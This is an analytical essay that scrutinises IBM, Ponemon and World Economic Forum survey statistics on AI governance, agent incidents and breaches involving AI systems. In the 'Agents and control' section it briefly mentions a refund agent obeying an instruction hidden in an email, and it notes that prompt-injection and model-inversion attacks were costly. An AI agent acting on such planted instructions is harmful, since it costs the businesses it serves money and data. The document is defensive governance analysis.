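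The rating also depends on who gives it. In the IBV's 2023 CEO study, 74% of CEOs said their teams had the right skills for generative AI, but only 29% of their C-suite colleagues agreed, according to the first edition of the IBV's book. In 2024, the IBV again found a gap, with about two-thirds of CEOs and half of technology leaders confident in their teams' skills with new technology. If opinions on governance differ as much, the share rating it good might have been much lower than the CEOs' 39% had the IBV asked the people who run the systems. Comparing companies would take facts an outsider could check, such as how many AI systems each one runs, how many have a named owner and when someone last audited them.

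## What the studies of 2025 and 2026 show

In June 2025 the IBV worked with AWS again, on *Cybersecurity 2028*, a report about how AI is changing security teams. The report doesn't give the share of AI projects that have a security component, and neither do the IBV's later reports on AI ethics and on coordinating AI systems, so readers can't tell from them whether that share has risen from 24%. *Cybersecurity 2028* does include the number 24% twice, but for measures unrelated to protecting AI: the share of organisations whose technology, security and talent strategies are aligned, and the share of cybersecurity work that relies on AI agents.

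The survey also asked how widely organisations could take particular measures against AI-related threats. The IBV and Oxford Economics questioned 1,013 executives in 17 countries in the first half of 2025, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Across most or virtually all of their uses of AI, half of the organisations could limit each user's access to AI systems to what that user needs, 43% could build security into AI systems across the organisation, 41% could monitor AI for unusual behaviour and 38% could run simulated attacks.

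The difference between the 43% and the 24% is not good evidence that security has improved, because the 43% is the share of organisations that cover most of their uses, while the 24% is a share of projects. A company that secured 40% of its projects would raise the project figure but would not count towards the 43%. The 2025 respondents also came from large organisations around the world rather than from the United States alone.

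*Cybersecurity 2028* repeats two results from the IBV's survey with Palo Alto Networks. Organisations had cancelled, postponed or held back more than one in four AI initiatives because of security concerns, and more than one in three organisations said that cyberattacks had already compromised their AI capabilities. The first result complicates the view that executives put innovation first, because some evidently let security stop a project. In the 2025 survey, 49% complained that new AI governance frameworks create too much friction.

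### Agents and control

A company securing a chatbot worries mainly about the model's inputs and outputs, but an agent can also act. Suppose a retailer lets an agent issue refunds. The retailer can lose money if the agent misreads a complaint or obeys an instruction hidden in an email, even if nobody has stolen the model or tampered with its training data. Encrypting the model won't prevent that, but a refund limit or a rule that a person must approve large payments will at least cap the loss.

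*The AI ethics trust engine*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value (IBV) in October 2025, warns that AI agents choose their own tools and are more likely than other AI to take irreversible actions. The IBV's *AI in motion*, from April 2026, recommends that every agent have its own identity, a clear owner and only the access its task requires, and that the company be able to withdraw that access immediately.

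The largest of the new surveys suggests that many companies are not there yet. For the IBV's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the institute and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives across 19 industries in early 2026. IBM (2026) announced the results on 8 June:

- 70% said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.
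- Two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers (CTOs) said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.
- 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing their governance.
- 11% felt completely ready for the scale of agent deployment they expected within a year.

"Completely" and "fully" are demanding standards. A CIO whose company buys its AI from a supplier does not fully control it, whatever the contract says, and a careful executive might never claim to be completely ready for anything. Technology leaders also have some interest in reporting that other departments are moving too fast for them. Still, 70% is a lot, and a CIO should know the answer to the question about tracking. That question covers technology in general, although ESG Dive (2026), a trade news site, reported the result as a finding about AI.

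The executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year. IBM defines an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a human had to correct, such as a wrongly addressed email or a leak of customer records. About 17% of the incidents, or nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. The announcement then gives a figure of 37% for incidents that exposed data or breached security. If this is a share of those nine, it amounts to about three a year per organisation. A few organisations with hundreds of incidents could account for much of the average.

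According to IBM, organisations that build control into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those with manual governance, which ESG Dive describes as human approval of every AI output. The definition of an incident favours the automated group, because an agent's mistaken refund counts if an employee catches it but may not count if software blocks it and no human has to correct anything. ESG Dive calls these "security incidents", but IBM's definition is broader.

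IBM adds that the organisations with built-in control deploy 16 times as many agents. If the 25% reduction refers to total incidents, they would have about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 / 16 ≈ 0.05). Such a large difference may well reflect different kinds of agent, or different ways of counting, as much as better control.

### Orchestration-led governance

*AI in motion* goes further and argues that governance allows companies to expand their use of AI. The IBV and the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries between late 2025 and early 2026. Their term *orchestration-led governance* means coordinating a company's AI through a shared platform that enforces the rules while the systems run. The retailer's written policy, for example, might require approval for refunds above $500. The platform would hold the payment until someone approved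 it, and would also show the company which agents it had and what they were doing.

Only 12% of companies had an orchestration platform, 18% kept a complete inventory of their AI and 27% knew where they were using it. The IBV reports that organisations with orchestration-led governance were 13 times more likely to be scaling AI beyond scattered trials. They also had 29% lower costs from "AI irregularities", which are revenue losses from compliance, operational, security or model failures.

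The foreword restates "13 times more likely" to scale AI as scaling it "thirteen times faster", but a company can be more likely to scale AI without doing it any faster. The IBV also leaves out the underlying percentages, which could be 26% and 2%, for example, or 91% and 7%. If 13 is a simple ratio of shares, no more than about 8% of the comparison group can have been scaling AI. Companies that aren't scaling AI have little to orchestrate.

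The label "organisations with orchestration-led governance" is also somewhat misleading. It refers to the top quartile of respondents on an index that combined measures of governance maturity and platform adoption. The IBV compared this group with the lowest quartile. But if only 12% of all respondents had a platform, at least half of the top quartile did not. Many of the supposed adopters must have scored highly because of good governance in general, or because they had partly introduced a platform.

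A further headline result is that a full orchestration approach has six times the productivity impact of compliance alone. The IBV's chart divides the total effect among five capabilities:

| Capability | Share of the productivity effect |
|---|---|
| Compliance | 16% |
| Transparency | 31% |
| AI risk management | 20% |
| Ethical AI | 16% |
| Orchestration | 17% |

The five contributions add up to 100%, about six times the 16% for compliance. Transparency contributes the most, while orchestration contributes 17%, hardly more than compliance. The chart supports doing several things instead of one, but it gives no special reason to buy an orchestration platform.

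### The business case for AI ethics

*The AI ethics trust engine* makes a similar argument about spending on AI ethics. The IBV produced it with the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a university partnership that IBM helps to fund, from a survey of 915 executives in 19 countries. The IBV ranked organisations by the share of their AI spending that went to ethics, including training, tools, staff and outside advice. The top quartile spent 10% or more, and the bottom quartile 5% or less. Over two years, the top quartile reported operating profit from AI averaging 30% higher.

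That 30% is a relative difference. The IBV compares the percentage change in operating profit that executives attribute to AI, and the scale on its chart ends at 9%. If the top group were at 7.8% and the bottom group at 6%, they would be 30% apart, so the gap is probably two percentage points or less. The IBV acknowledges that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit, and that the link is most likely related to how mature an organisation's use of AI is.

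Spending on ethics doesn't guarantee good governance. In the same survey, 53% of respondents called their governing bodies for AI ethics ineffective, 62% reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, and only 37% had even partly adopted an inventory of AI projects.

The report also adds to the IBV's inconsistent figures on ethics spending. It puts ethics spending in 2024 at 7% of AI spending, against a projection of 4.3%, and concludes that organisations consistently exceed their own predictions. But the projection comes from a 2024 survey and the actual figure from the 2025 one. Unless the same organisations answered both, the report is comparing one group's prediction with another group's reported spending.

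### Does governance cause the better results?

Both reports find that companies with more governance do better with AI. Governance probably helps, because a company that knows which agents it runs can shut down the useless ones and catch failures early. But the surveys don't show how much of the difference is due to governance.

Success with AI may lead companies to adopt governance, rather than the other way around. A bank with 200 AI systems in use, for example, needs a platform to coordinate them and has the profits to pay for one. Or success and governance may both result from something else, such as clean data, skilled engineers or a competent chief executive. The IBV in effect admits this in its remark about AI maturity.

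The outcomes are also executives' own estimates. Few accounting systems record how much operating profit comes from AI, so respondents have to judge, and someone who has just approved an expensive governance programme would like to think it worked. The error in the estimated cost of irregularities could go in either direction. A company that doesn't know where its AI is will overlook some of its losses, so the survey would understate the cost of bad governance, and the true benefit of good governance would be larger than 29%.

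Some of the results are close to circular. The IBV chose its top group partly for mature governance, which normally includes visibility into AI, and then reports that this group is more than twice as likely to have full visibility into its AI. According to IBM's method note for the technology leaders study, the analysts segmented organisations by "preparedness and efficiency", so the resulting groups would be expected to differ on both.

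In *Cybersecurity 2028*, the IBV compared organisations that had integrated their technology, security and talent strategies with those that hadn't. It found little correlation between strategy and performance on six measures, including returns on security spending, number of breaches and time to contain them. This is a useful corrective to the institute's other reports, which credit similar good management with large gains, although integrating strategies is not the same as governing AI.

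*AI in motion* attributes cuts of 58% and 62% in IBM's own data-clearing time to the company's centralised governance framework. The October 2024 guide linked the same cuts to a data provenance standard. Both changes may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed.

An experiment could test whether governance improves results. A company with 60 agent projects could randomly choose 30 to get built-in controls now and give the other 30 the same controls six months later. In the meantime, it would use system logs to count incidents per thousand agent actions, including incidents that software stopped automatically, and record how long each project took to launch. Random selection would keep richer or better-run projects from ending up mostly in one group. Comparing whole companies is harder, but researchers could follow the same firms for several years,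 before and after a new law forced some of them to adopt controls. Even a survey of the same companies each year would show whether the governance or the profits came first.

### Evidence from breaches

IBM also sponsors the yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study, which examines organisations that have had data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM analyses and publishes it. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. For the 2026 edition, it studied 602 organisations with breaches in the following twelve months. *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, compares many of the results.

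| Share of breached organisations | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach of their AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Had no AI governance policy in force | 63% | 68% |
| – no policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| – policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

These are the best figures for judging change since 2024, because Ponemon covered the same topics in both years and matched the samples by industry, size and region. They describe only organisations that had a breach, so the 21% whose AI systems were compromised are a share of those organisations, not of all companies. The organisations also differ from year to year, and Ponemon did not choose them at random. Ponemon believes the samples lean towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

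Ponemon warns that margins of error do not apply to such a sample. As a rough guide, though, two random samples of 600 could easily differ by five points by chance. The rise from 63% to 68% in the share of organisations without a policy in force is therefore weak evidence that governance got worse, particularly as fewer organisations had no policy at all. The doubling of shadow AI incidents is much too large to put down to chance. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that these breaches also became more expensive.

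The most quoted result concerns access controls, which determine who or what may use an AI system. Of the organisations with a breach of their AI, 97% lacked proper controls in the 2025 edition and 92% in the 2026 one. Interpreting those percentages requires knowing how common the controls are among all organisations. For 2026, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the share using access controls on AI models and data at 40%, or about 241 of the 602 organisations. Some 126 organisations had a breach of their AI, and only about 10 of those had proper controls. If both questions used the same definition of controls, attackers breached the AI of about 4% of the organisations that had them and 32% of those that did not.

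An eightfold difference is large enough to take seriously, and it concerns a specific measure rather than "maturity". Hindsight probably inflates it, because people whose AI has just suffered a breach will seldom call their controls proper. Organisations with access controls are also likely to have other protections, which may account for some of the difference.

According to IBM (2026), the most common causes of these breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). This fits the advice in the May 2024 report to look first at the supply chain. Attacks on the model itself were the most expensive, at about $6 million each for prompt injection and for *model inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers.

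The breach study links AI governance to a smaller financial benefit than the IBV does. In the 2025 edition, breaches cost about $147,000 less than average at organisations with AI governance policies and $192,000 less at those with AI governance technology, or 3% to 4% of the $4.44 million average. These findings are also associations, and Ponemon extrapolates the costs from interviews instead of taking them from company accounts.

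Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 38% of organisations required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45%. This comparison needs care because the 45% in the 2025 edition covers only the 37% of organisations that already had an AI governance policy. About 17% of all the organisations studied that year therefore required such approval.

### A survey from outside IBM

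The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting firm Accenture, has contrasting results. The Forum asked respondents whether their organisation had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In the 2025 edition, 37% said yes, compared with 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026), the 804 respondents in 92 countries included top executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from government and civil society.

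A rise of 27 points on an identical question is the clearest sign of progress in any of these surveys, although the mix of respondents may have changed between editions. It can be consistent with Ponemon's results, because the Forum asked a broad group about a process, which might be a thorough test or a one-page questionnaire for suppliers, while Ponemon asked organisations with a recent breach about policies. Companies may also be checking more of the tools employees submit for approval while employees use more tools they never submit. A company could truthfully answer yes to the Forum and still have a shadow AI incident the same year.

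The Forum's question is also closer than any of the IBV's recent ones to what the IBV asked in 2023, when 94% of executives said it was important to secure AI before deployment. But the 64% is the share of organisations with a process, not of projects with protection, so it does not update the 24%. The IBV's own later figures do not update it either.
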